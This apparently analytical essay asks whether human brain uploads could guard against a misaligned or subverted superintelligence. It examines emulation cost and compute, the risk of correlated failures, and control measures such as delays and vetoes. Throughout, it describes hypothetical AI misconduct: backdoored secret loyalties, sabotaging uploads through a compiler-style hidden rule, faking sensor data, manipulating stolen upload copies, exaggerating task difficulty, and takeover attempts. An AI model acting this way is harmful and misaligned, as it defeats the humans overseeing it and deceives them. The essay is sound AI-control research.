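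Betley and colleagues showed on a small scale how such a loyalty might escape detection. They trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. Its broader misbehaviour also appeared only with the trigger, so testers who did not know the trigger would have seen little wrong. Such a loyalty might also come from the grader. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments in which a judging model's hidden traits passed to another model through the scores it gave. The effects were small and uneven, and the traits were trivial, such as a preference for one animal over another. These results fall far short of showing that a grader could plant a working loyalty to a general.

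An AI secretly loyal to certain people could serve everyone well until those people signaled it to act for them. Its guards would have to watch those people too, by finding out who had access to the training data and the graders and whether any change had bypassed the usual review. The guards might have to act against the government or company that employs them.

### The AI may change what people want

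An AI could also do what people want every year while helping to change what they want. Suppose that a country's AI runs its schools, news summaries and public consultations, and that 90 per cent of citizens want elected officials to keep a veto over it. The AI's decisions usually turn out well, and support for the veto falls by 3 per cent of its level each year, which is about the margin of error of an ordinary opinion poll. After forty years only 27 per cent still want the veto, and the AI abolishes it because most people ask it to.

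An AI could pass every test for forty years, with nobody lying, and still produce a result that citizens in the first year would probably have objected to. If citizens in the fortieth year approve of that result, whether the AI is still aligned depends on which group is asked.

Training could make this more likely. If an AI is scored on people's approval, it can do as well by making them easier to please as by pleasing them. Yet people's wishes also change without AI, often for the better, and an AI that could never influence anyone could not answer questions. How a change came about seems to matter, for instance whether people heard the case for keeping the veto and would approve of the AI's influence if they saw all of it. But they would judge that influence by standards it had helped to shape.

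A guard would need to know what people used to want. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) note in *AGI and Lock-in* that emulation could preserve entire human minds, which could then be asked about future choices. Uploads that had kept running might have changed their minds too, but one stored in the first year could confirm that people had wanted the veto and explain why. It could not show that the earlier view was right, since someone stored in 1800 would object to many things that almost everyone now endorses.

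### Could error correction keep the AI's goals fixed?

*AGI and Lock-in* also makes the best case against expecting drift. It argues that AI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

Human institutions change partly because they pass their values on through people who forget, reinterpret and die. Digital error correction can protect stored software from such changes. In the simplest scheme, a computer stores each bit three times and regularly restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, independently of the others, the chance that at least two flip between the same checks is about three in a trillion. More copies reduce that chance further, and an institution could spread them across the planet so that no local accident would destroy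 them all.

An AI could stop acting on its goals even if a description of them is preserved. It has to learn about a changing world, and humans seem to store their values among the same habits and intuitions that experience changes. If AI systems are similar, learning could shift their values. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the institution start a completely reset copy of the AI whenever it faces an important or unfamiliar decision. It could brief several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer. It could also frequently reset the AI systems that do routine work, and have other AI systems supervise those that need a long memory.

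Majority votes could remove random drift. If 11 AI systems vote and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted to the same wrong answer, the chance that most of them give that answer is about 0.03 per cent. But if the systems drift together because they all learn the same mistaken lesson, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many vote. Finnveden and colleagues claim only that votes remove effectively random drift. For systematic drift, they rely on comparing copies with different experiences and inspecting the AI's reasoning. A cautious institution could also keep its AI away from ideas that might change its values, at the extreme by halting philosophy or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

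They claim that this is feasible but say little about whether anyone will do it. They assume that AI of roughly human ability is available, and suspect that people could solve alignment given enough time and effort. Their institution would last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. On those assumptions, their argument greatly weakens the case for expecting an aligned AI to drift eventually.

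Error correction does much less against the other failures. If testers misjudged the AI in its first year, error correction would preserve a wrong goal or a secret loyalty as faithfully as the right goal. A reset copy might also repeat an honest error, because it would start with the same blind spots. Finnveden and colleagues warn that stable institutions could threaten humanity's future if they implemented poorly chosen and inflexible values.

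### Early, or indefinitely?

The case for a permanent hedge depends mostly on whether new failures keep arising. Suppose that the AI has a 5 per cent chance of being misaligned or subverted at the start, and that an AI without these flaws has a 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong each year. The later risk adds up to only about 1 per cent over the first decade. If the yearly risk stays constant, the total reaches 63 per cent over a thousand years, and people who dismantled the hedge after fifty years would be unprotected against most of it. If resets and better testing instead halve the yearly risk every decade, the later risk never totals more than about 2 per cent, so most of the danger is present at the start.

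The possibility that an AI could lock in its goals makes the years around the handoff even more important, because uploads could do the most good then. If those goals are good, people will need a hedge less and less, but if they are bad, the uploads must stop the AI before it becomes too strong to remove. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could easily watch everyone else and prevent them from building a rival power, and uploads capable of overruling the AI would be such a power.

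A longer watch would still make sense if the AI kept learning in ways that resets could not undo, or if people kept retraining it, which would give insiders new chances to subvert it. It would also make sense for anyone who counts the slow change in human wishes as a failure, since that change might take decades to become visible. But a permanent guard that was ready only thirty years after the handoff would miss the period when it was probably needed most.

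## Could human uploads be ready in time, and could they keep pace?

As of late 2026, nobody can emulate a worm's brain. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections in 1986. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, simulations can now reproduce some of the worm's basic behaviours. But in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng says scientists have not managed to emulate its brain activity. Deng concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information, and wants to add each connection's chemical signature and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

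### From flies to humans

Researchers have gone further with fruit flies. In 2025 they released a complete map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have about 166,000 neurons. In June 2026 *Nature* published a map of a fly's entire nervous system that also traces how it interacts with the body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that much of the control of behaviour seems to lie in local circuits spread through the body, which challenges the idea that the brain controls behaviour centrally. If humans are at all similar, a scan of the brain alone might leave out something an upload needs.

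Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fly that follows a taste to food, stops on the way to brush dust off its antennae, and starts to eat. Every 15 milliseconds, the software feeds sensory signals into a model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain (a real fly has over 1,000 of these) and uses it to steer a simulated body with 87 joints.

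The brain model's developers took the connections from a real fly's brain and adjusted only one number, the overall strength of a synapse. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model was right in 91 per cent of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. So researchers can learn a good deal about simple behaviour from wiring. But separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, work out how to walk and move the legs. The simulated fly's vision has little effect on what it does, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. Eon Systems warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone is enough. An uploaded human acting as a guard would depend heavily on what the model leaves out, since it would have to learn about the AI and remember what it learned.

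A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons. The largest piece researchers have densely mapped is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and current projects aim for pieces ten times that size. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain in five years would take 40 to 50 multi-beam electron microscopes. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect a complete map to take another 10 to 15 years.

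The human brain is more than a thousand times larger again. At current speeds, imaging one in a decade would take about 30,000 electron microscopes running in parallel, and the images would fill at least two billion one-terabyte drives. A scan also doesn't show how the neurons behave. Researchers can record most of the neurons in a living young zebrafish, but Zanichelli and colleagues think this will probably never be possible in a human. Anyone making an upload would therefore have to infer each neuron's behavior from its shape and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

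*NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) proposes a roadmap with a rough copy of a mouse brain within five years and a working digital twin of the human brain in twenty. The twin would not have to keep any particular person's memories. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports about a 50 per cent chance of whole brain emulation by 2064, an estimate it credits to Sandberg and Bostrom. Both dates would be too late if superintelligence arrives in the next decade.

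### What would it cost to scan one brain?

Some people think money could bring the date forward. In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, presented a plan that might produce human uploads before 2040 with unlimited funding. It relies on expansion microscopy, in which technicians make preserved tissue swell until light microscopes can see details that would otherwise be too small. In *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, davidad estimates the cost of scanning one brain in ten years:

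- Volume: 1,400 cm³, swollen 11 times in each direction, is about 1.9 m³.
- Work: a microscope covers 10⁻¹⁴ m³ a second, so the brain takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
- Microscopes: ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so the project needs about 600,000 of them.
- Cost: at $200,000 each, they come to $120 billion.

At one per square metre, the microscopes would fill a hall about 780 metres on each side. Mass production could make them much cheaper. If the price fell by 20 per cent each time the number built doubled, the last would cost 1.4 per cent as much as the first.

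A synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, would be faster. It takes about 600 seconds per cubic millimetre, and davidad assumes that engineers could make it ten times faster. The same swollen brain would then take a little over 3,000 years on one beamline (a station where X-rays leave the ring), or ten years on about 300. At $10 million each, 300 beamlines would cost $3 billion.

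But X-rays can't distinguish many molecules, which may be a serious problem. Thought is too fast for chemicals to travel far, so davidad argues that the brain must do most of its quick thinking with electrical signals across cell membranes. Proteins in the membranes shape those signals, and a scan would have to show how many of each kind there are. Light microscopes might do this with coloured tags, though nobody has shown that this works for enough kinds. The cheap X-ray method works only if researchers can predict the proteins from the shapes of the cells. In the 2023 discussion, davidad gave about a 70 per cent chance that membrane proteins would be an obstacle.

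Even a perfect model of these quick signals might not be enough. Most useful work takes people minutes, hours or weeks, and their synapses change as they learn. According to davidad, uploads made by any process known at the time would probably be unable to learn or form memories. One commenter imagined an upload of the physicist Edward Witten that knew everything Witten knew on the day of the scan but couldn't build on it to write groundbreaking papers. Another pointed out that some of a worm's learning happens over several hours in proteins inside its neurons, and would not show up in the connections. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, responded with eight examples to support a pessimistic view of uploading without reverse-engineering the brain.

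An upload that can't form new memories might still serve as a limited guard. Operators could start it fresh each morning, give it one maintenance log and ask whether anything looked wrong. It could leave written notes for its next run. davidad thinks such uploads could be enough to reduce the danger from AI if people can break hard problems into small pieces that separate workers solve, but is very unsure whether people can do this. Tracking a slow change in an AI's goals over many years seems harder to divide up than checking a log.

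### Would an early start make AI more dangerous?

To have uploads ready before superintelligence, people would have to speed up brain research now. One objection is that unfinished work would mostly help AI developers. A project to emulate a human would discover how some neurons learn, or how one region plans movements, long before it could run anyone's mind, and its discoveries would become more useful to AI developers as it got closer to its goal. Secrecy might help, but would be hard to maintain in a programme with hundreds of thousands of microscopes.

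Machine learning could make the problem worse. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest studying small animals closely and training models to predict how neurons function from their structure, which is a reasonable way to fill gaps in the data. But if the first human emulation didn't think well, its developers would be tempted to train the missing parts until it did. They might end up with a capable AI that has some human parts but no reliable human loyalties, because training a system to be useful is much easier than checking that it is useful in the way a particular person was.

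Better microscopes probably help AI developers less than better models of how neurons learn, so people could reduce the risk of speeding up AI by working on scanning first and storing the images until later. Some risk would remain, because recordings of brain activity could also be used to train AI.

Once a superintelligence exists, unfinished uploading research is of little use to AI developers. But it might still help someone build a rival if governments had allowed one aligned superintelligence and banned all others.

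By then, AI could also do most of the work on uploading. One participant in the 2023 discussion ranked the parts of davidad's plan by how soon AI could speed them up. From soonest to latest, they were tracing neurons in images, modelling how neurons behave, designing better scans, engineering the microscopes and managing the factories. Another participant thought the hardest part would be working out what a failed emulation was missing, which takes human-level understanding or better, but a superintelligence could help with this and all the other parts.

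People are therefore unlikely to have uploads ready on their own before superintelligence arrives. The AI would probably have to build them, and it is unclear whether anyone could trust uploads made that way. If people needed thirty years to make uploads and the AI could do the work ten times as fast, there would still be none for the first three years. An AI with other goals could lengthen that delay by reporting that the problem was harder than expected.

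### How much computing would the uploads need?

If people do get working uploads, whether the uploads could keep pace depends partly on how much detail they have to include. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated that a model in which neurons send each other brief electrical pulses would need about 10¹⁸ operations a second. A model of the electrical behaviour of each part of every neuron would need about 10²², and one that also tracked the chemicals inside would need about 10²⁵.

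Other estimates are lower, but they often aren't estimates of what it would take to reproduce a particular person. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts a figure of 10¹⁵ from a survey by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which is for matching the brain's competence in a brain-like way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and says that this much computing would not by itself reproduce a human mind.

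Consider a team of 1,000 uploads running at 100 times human speed. At 10¹⁸ operations a second for each upload at normal speed, the team needs

1,000 × 100 × 10¹⁸ = 10²³ operations a second

A leading AI chip of the mid-2020s performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the team would need 100 million of them. That probably exceeds the world's stock at the end of 2026. If each chip used one kilowatt, including cooling, together they would draw 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of average electricity use in the United States. The answer changes enormously with the level of detail:

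| What the model has to reproduce | Operations a second for one upload at human speed | Chips for 1,000 uploads at 100 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-like competence, as in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* | 10¹⁵ | 100 thousand |
| Pulses between neurons | 10¹⁸ | 100 million |
| Electrical behaviour within each neuron | 10²² | 1 trillion |
| Chemicals within each neuron | 10²⁵ | 1,000 trillion |

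Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second. If human neurons need the same, an upload would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, and the team would need 3 million to 30 million chips. A few large companies might manage 3 million. Meeting the requirements in the last two rows of the table would take an entirely new kind of hardware.

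Counting operations also leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues consider tighter limits for large brains. They estimate that each mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, so one upload would take up the memory of at least 4,500 of the largest chips they mention, however slowly it ran. Because making another copy requires more memory but running an upload faster doesn't, operators short of memory would do better with a few very fast uploads than with many slow ones, as long as the links between chips could keep up.

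Human uploads can't keep pace with AI at present. The largest brain simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 86 billion simplified neurons and ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. Its wiring comes from statistical patterns in brain scans, so it isn't a copy of anyone's brain. To run at 100 times human speed, it would have to be at least 6,500 times faster. In the discussion of davidad's plan, one sceptic guessed that a single upload running at about the speed of a chatbot would need 1.2 million chips costing $30 billion, and doubted that anyone could connect or cool them.

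### Better chips help both sides

Hardware will improve. If a future chip performed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the team in the example would need only 100,000 chips. But the AI would use the new chips too, so a more important figure is how much thinking the uploads can do for each hour of thinking the AI does. If each AI mind is about as capable as an upload, then

R = S/(1 − S) × a/u

Here S is the uploads' share of all computing, and a and u are the operations per second that one AI mind and one upload need to think at human speed. Suppose the uploads get 10 per cent of the computing, an upload needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, and an AI mind needs 10¹⁵ because it doesn't have to copy a brain. The uploads then get one hour of thinking for every 9,000 that the AI gets. They would need 99.9 per cent of all computing to get as much thinking time as the AI. The total number of chips isn't in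 the formula, so building more doesn't change the ratio unless the uploads get a larger share.

The uploads are in a better position if the AI has to spend most of its time on useful work. If inspectors check what each data centre is doing, and the AI can hide only a thousandth of its computing, it would have nine hours of secret thinking for each hour the uploads have. The uploads would still be at a disadvantage, but a much smaller one, and they would gain more from good accounting of the world's chips than from a faster chip.

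Reducing the computation that emulation needs would also help. Engineers might find that they can leave out most of a neuron's detail without affecting the person's behaviour. They would have to test how each shortcut affected the person's values as well as their skills.

### Can speed make up for better thinking?

So far the comparison has assumed that an hour of the AI's thinking is worth no more than an hour of an upload's, but an hour of a superintelligence's thinking would be worth much more. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who discussed the position and voted on each move. They had a day for each move and made the game very difficult for Kasparov, but he won, so their numbers and time did not fully make up for his greater ability.

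More uploads, or faster ones, help most with problems that any one of them might solve eventually. Suppose the uploads have to spot a flaw in the AI's plan, and one person working for a year has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it. The team of 1,000 at 100 times human speed does 100,000 person-years of work in a calendar year, which gives it about a 63 per cent chance. But if the flaw depends on ideas that no human mind can grasp, the chance stays at zero however long they work. Nobody knows how many of a superintelligence's plans would be like that. People can often check an answer they could never have found, as students do with a proof, so the uploads might understand more than they could invent.

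In the 2024 interview for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin explained the doubt about merging with AI by comparing intelligence to flight. Someone who wanted to fly from New York to London as fast as possible would not build a plane around a bird, because the plane is so much more powerful that the bird would only slow it down. Wiblin thought human brains would slow down an AI in the same way. Companies and countries that have to adopt AI to compete would also have to drop the human part, unless someone could ban AI that lacks a human part.

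Buterin replied that intelligence differs from flight because success in the world often depends on playing political games, whereas engineers can state the problem of flight precisely and solve it with almost no knowledge of society. He cited Hanson's theory that human intelligence evolved mainly for such games, including deceiving others and detecting their deception. Developers also train AI on huge amounts of human writing and video, so in a sense AI is already partly modelled on humans. But he accepted that competition might eventually remove whatever was human, and even select against consciousness.

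They were discussing links between brains and computers, not uploads that oversee an AI from outside. Buterin's reply is still somewhat persuasive for uploads in that role, because much of their job would be detecting deception. But people evolved to catch other people lying, and an AI may not give itself away as a person would. A superintelligence would also, by definition, have better social skills than the best humans, so the uploads' advantage would probably be greatest against an AI not yet far beyond human ability. Wiblin's point about competition applies almost directly to the hedge. Uploads take up chips that could run more AI, and a country whose AI has to wait for their approval may fall behind one whose AI doesn't.

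The uploads could try to close the gap by adding memory, linking their minds together, or letting an AI do more of their reasoning. Each change would help them follow what the AI is doing, but would also make them less like the people others had reason to trust, and might change their values. Uploads that changed enough to keep up may therefore no longer offer what people wanted from a human guard. Modest changes could still be worth making. A larger working memory, for example, seems less likely to change someone's character than a redesigned system of motivation.

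### Does a guard have to match the AI?

Parity would matter most in an open fight. If the AI already ran the power stations and factories and could repair whatever the uploads damaged, a weaker force would probably lose. But uploads might prevent a fight if they could notice a failure, slow it down, or withhold something the AI needed. No author here works out how much weaker than the AI they could be and still do this. Buterin discusses the related idea that good government in human societies survives more easily where the surroundings favour defence, as in Switzerland, which mountains helped to protect while Nazi-controlled territory surrounded it. People could arrange the surroundings to favour the uploads too, preferably before giving the AI much control.

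To detect a takeover attempt, the uploads need to recognise only one of its steps. Suppose that taking over a country's power stations and air defences requires 40 separate steps, and that the uploads have an independent 5 per cent chance of recognising each one. They would recognise at least one about 87 per cent of the time. A more capable AI might disguise its steps well enough to reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent each, and the uploads would then detect the attempt only about 4 per cent of the time. The uploads could therefore be much less capable than the AI and still detect a takeover attempt, but not if the gap became too large.

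Uploads that noticed something suspicious would also need time to act. Suppose they need 30 subjective days to check the evidence and agree on a response. At 100 times human speed, this takes about seven hours, too long to stop a forty-minute takeover. Even at 1,000 times human speed, it takes 43 minutes. But if the power stations accepted new access codes only after a 24-hour wait, the team running at 100 times human speed would have plenty of time. The wait would have to be built into equipment that the AI couldn't alter, such as a mechanical timer in a locked building. Adding it could be much cheaper than making a thousand minds run ten times faster.

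Refusal requires the least speed. Suppose nobody can start up a new data centre without signatures from three of five uploads, which run in separate places on hardware the AI doesn't control. The uploads wouldn't have to outwit the AI or even understand its plans, because they could refuse whatever they didn't understand. But as the AI improved, they would reject more and more good plans along with the bad ones. After a few years the government might take away their veto, or the uploads might start signing things they couldn't follow. The AI might also persuade them to sign, or find a way to do without their permission. For instance, a veto over the electricity supply would do little to constrain the AI once it had built its own power stations.

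## Would uploads fail separately from the AI, or along with it?

A common-cause failure could disable uploads along with the AI, however capable and loyal the uploads were. A hospital's backup generator has the same weakness if it is in the basement, because the flood that cuts off the grid could also flood the generator.

Suppose the AI has a 5 per cent chance of failing and the uploads have a 20 per cent chance of failing to stop it. If the two failures are independent, both happen 0.05 × 0.20 = 1 per cent of the time. Now suppose that half of the AI's failures also disable the uploads, perhaps because the AI runs their power supply. The chance that both fail is then

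0.05 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.20 = 3 per cent

If uploads and the AI share some causes of failure, making the uploads more reliable would barely reduce the risk that both fail. Cutting the uploads' own failure rate from 20 to 2 per cent would lower that joint risk only from 3 to about 2.6 per cent, compared with a fall from 1 to 0.1 per cent if the failures were independent.

Even a modest correlation between the failures can do this much damage. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim. It holds for any two failures:

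P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between the failures, which is zero if they are independent. If the AI's failure rate is 5 per cent and the uploads' is 20 per cent, a correlation of 0.23 gives a 3 per cent risk that both fail. A correlation of 0.46 raises that risk to 5 per cent, so the uploads fail every time the AI does and the hedge is worthless.

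### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Software engineers once hoped to get reliable programs by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and follow the majority, a method called N-version programming. Like the majority votes that protect stored data, it relies on the versions failing independently.

The best-known test of that assumption is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program, from the same specification, that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the project with each other. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its 241 results per test with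 those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest succeeded on more than 99 per cent of the tests. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, this would have happened only about 126 times. On two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all appeared in programs from both universities. For example, more than one student forgot the same one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line, when the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees.

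Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working separately make mistakes in the same places. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

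Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study produced 48 working programs, using 5 coding tools, a range of models and 3 programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many made the same geometrical mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

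Voting still helped, cutting the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two better programs could easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members failed on the same inputs.

An upload could misjudge how fast an aquifer refills, just as the AI did, because that rate is hard to estimate. Uploads' different origin gives little protection against errors caused by the difficulty of the problem.

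### Do AI systems share more mistakes with one another than with people?

A second AI from another company would be a much simpler safeguard than an upload, but AI systems seem to make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them.

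The overlap can be larger on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84 per cent of the questions right, but the best single model got 90.5 per cent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models is worth. The formula is

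n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

By the same measure, panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and then drew the panels' votes at random from the same people's pooled answers. But forecasting shows a similar gap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three leading models, and cites earlier research that puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

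Average correlations can also understate how often everything fails at once, which is the rare case a hedge is meant for. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 5.2 per cent of the problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted from the correlations between pairs of models, though that result rests on only 17 such problems.

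If an AI guard's failures had a correlation of 0.39 with the main AI's, the risk of both failing in the earlier example would be 4.4 per cent, only slightly below the original 5 per cent. Nobody knows whether figures from quizzes carry over to attempts to take power, but they suggest that getting the guard from a different company is weak evidence that it would fail independently.

Independent errors also aren't enough if the upload is bad at catching false claims. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. Suppose the AI gets 10 per cent of its claims wrong. If a second AI with the same error rate checked them, and the two AIs' errors had a correlation of 0.3, 3.7 per cent of all the claims would be false and go uncaught. With an upload that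 missed half the false claims, that figure would be 5 per cent, even if its errors were independent of the AI's.

### How different are human minds?

People and AI models find different things difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested people and 18 models on questions written to make models fail. People did worst on mathematics and algorithms and best on questions about images, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on images. The people and the models did not answer exactly the same questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

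People and AI models look more alike in everyday reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models simple questions about cause and effect. In one, soup is on a table when someone turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Both people and models often missed that the soup wasn't on the stove. The strongest models made fewer errors than people, and their answers matched people's less closely. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) also finds that models' errors fall into much the same categories as people's. Models learn from human writing, so they may well pick up human misconceptions along with knowledge.

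All these studies measure mistakes about facts and reasoning. The hedge depends at least as much on motives, and the case that uploads would fail independently of the AI is strongest there. A person's values come from evolution and upbringing. If a faulty grader taught an AI to seek high scores, or an insider planted a secret loyalty in its training data, neither would have affected the values of someone who grew up in the 1990s. A second AI, by contrast, might have learned from the same data, under a similar grader, or from the first AI's outputs. Nobody can test this argument until uploads exist.

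Kohli's formula supports using several different people more than many copies of one person. If the errors of 10,000 copies had a correlation of 0.9, the copies would be equivalent to about 1.1 independent judges. Ten different people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to about 3.6.

### What would the uploads share with the AI?

Uploads and the AI could depend on the same power station even though they have separate origins. If the AI managed the grid, it could cut off power to the uploads' data centre. Diesel generators might keep the uploads running for days or weeks. Copies stored elsewhere would survive, but they couldn't act as a safeguard until someone found a computer and power to run them.

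The chips would probably come from the same factories too, since a large team of uploads might need millions of them. If the AI had designed those chips, it could have included a way to stop them. Replacing them might be difficult. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that an emulation closely fitted to one operator's special hardware might be hard to move to another's.

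Uploads in a data centre would also depend on electronic data to learn about the outside world. If the AI ran the cameras and stock records at a port, it could show the uploads full fuel tanks while trucks were emptying them. Even 10,000 uploads would all agree that nothing was wrong if they saw the same false pictures. Inspectors who could walk to the port, or gauges that the AI had never controlled, would reduce this risk more than extra uploads.

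The uploads would probably have to read what the AI wrote as well, and a superintelligence would be more persuasive than any human. Being software would make them easier targets. Linssen and Koene note that outsiders could read an emulated person's memories and mental states comparatively easily, because all the neural activity is accessible. An AI that stole a copy of an upload could try an argument on it, reset it and try another. If each argument had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of working, the AI would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding one that worked in 5,000 attempts. It could then use that argument on every running copy of the same person.

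Whether the AI could steal a copy depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the risk from emulation in general is closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computers' processing time, but is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if that time is easy to steal. Eckersley and Sandberg think that publishing work openly makes emulation safer if people can secure the computers that run it, but may make it more dangerous if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure. They tentatively lean towards thinking openness is safer, and so favour open research and free software.

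Uploads that guard a superintelligence would face a far stronger attacker than any human hacker. If the AI could break into any computer it could reach, the uploads might do more harm than good, because the AI would gain their chips and copies of people whose orders soldiers and officials had learned to obey. Keeping the uploads off public networks would help, but they need some connection to watch the AI and act against it. Openness about the emulation software might be a better policy here than for uploads in general. If the AI had written the software, secrecy would hide the design only from the people trying to check it.

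### What if the AI builds the uploads?

If the AI does build the uploads, people will want to inspect its work. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture by Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984), shows why that might not be enough. Thompson built up an attack in three stages on the compiler, the program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

1. A program can print an exact copy of its own code, and can carry any amount of extra material along with it.
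2. A compiler can keep knowledge that no longer appears in its code. Programmers usually write a compiler in its own language and use the old version to translate the new one. Thompson's example was a new symbol for the character that moves text down the page. A programmer first tells the compiler that the symbol means character number 11, and translates it once. After that, the code can define the symbol simply as itself, because the working compiler already knows the number.
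3. A programmer can hide sabotage in the same way. Thompson added a rule that made the compiler insert a secret password whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's code would have seen this, so Thompson added a second rule, which inserted both rules whenever the compiler translated a new version of itself. After translating the compiler once, Thompson could delete both rules from the code. Every later version would still contain them.

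Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from a program they have reason to distrust. Sabotage at lower levels, such as the instructions built into a processor, would be even harder to find. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of online notes, Thompson actually carried out the attack, and it was discovered because a mistake made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself.

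A misaligned AI could do something similar with uploads. Suppose it writes the software that turns brain images into a working model. The software models most brains accurately, but one rule makes it alter some connections when it detects the brain of someone chosen as a guard, so that the upload will trust any message containing a certain phrase. A second rule copies both rules into whatever tools engineers use to write the next version, and engineers who read the published code find neither rule.

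Uploads would be harder to check than a compiler. Anyone who found Thompson's password rule would have understood what it did, but no one knows how to read a person's loyalties from a map of the brain. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so an AI that altered one in a million would change 100 million of them. If honest scanning got one in a thousand wrong, those changes would be hidden among a thousand times as many ordinary errors. We don't know whether so small a change could create a loyalty.

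This danger depends on when the AI goes wrong. Suppose that, of its 5 per cent chance of failing, 3 percentage points come from bad goals it already has when it builds the uploads, and 2 come from later drift. If it always sabotages the uploads in the first case and builds them honestly in the second, the AI and the uploads both fail 3 + (2 × 0.20) = 3.4 per cent of the time. Uploads made by the AI could therefore guard against later drift, but would offer almost no protection against an AI that was misaligned from the start.

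### How could anyone check an upload?

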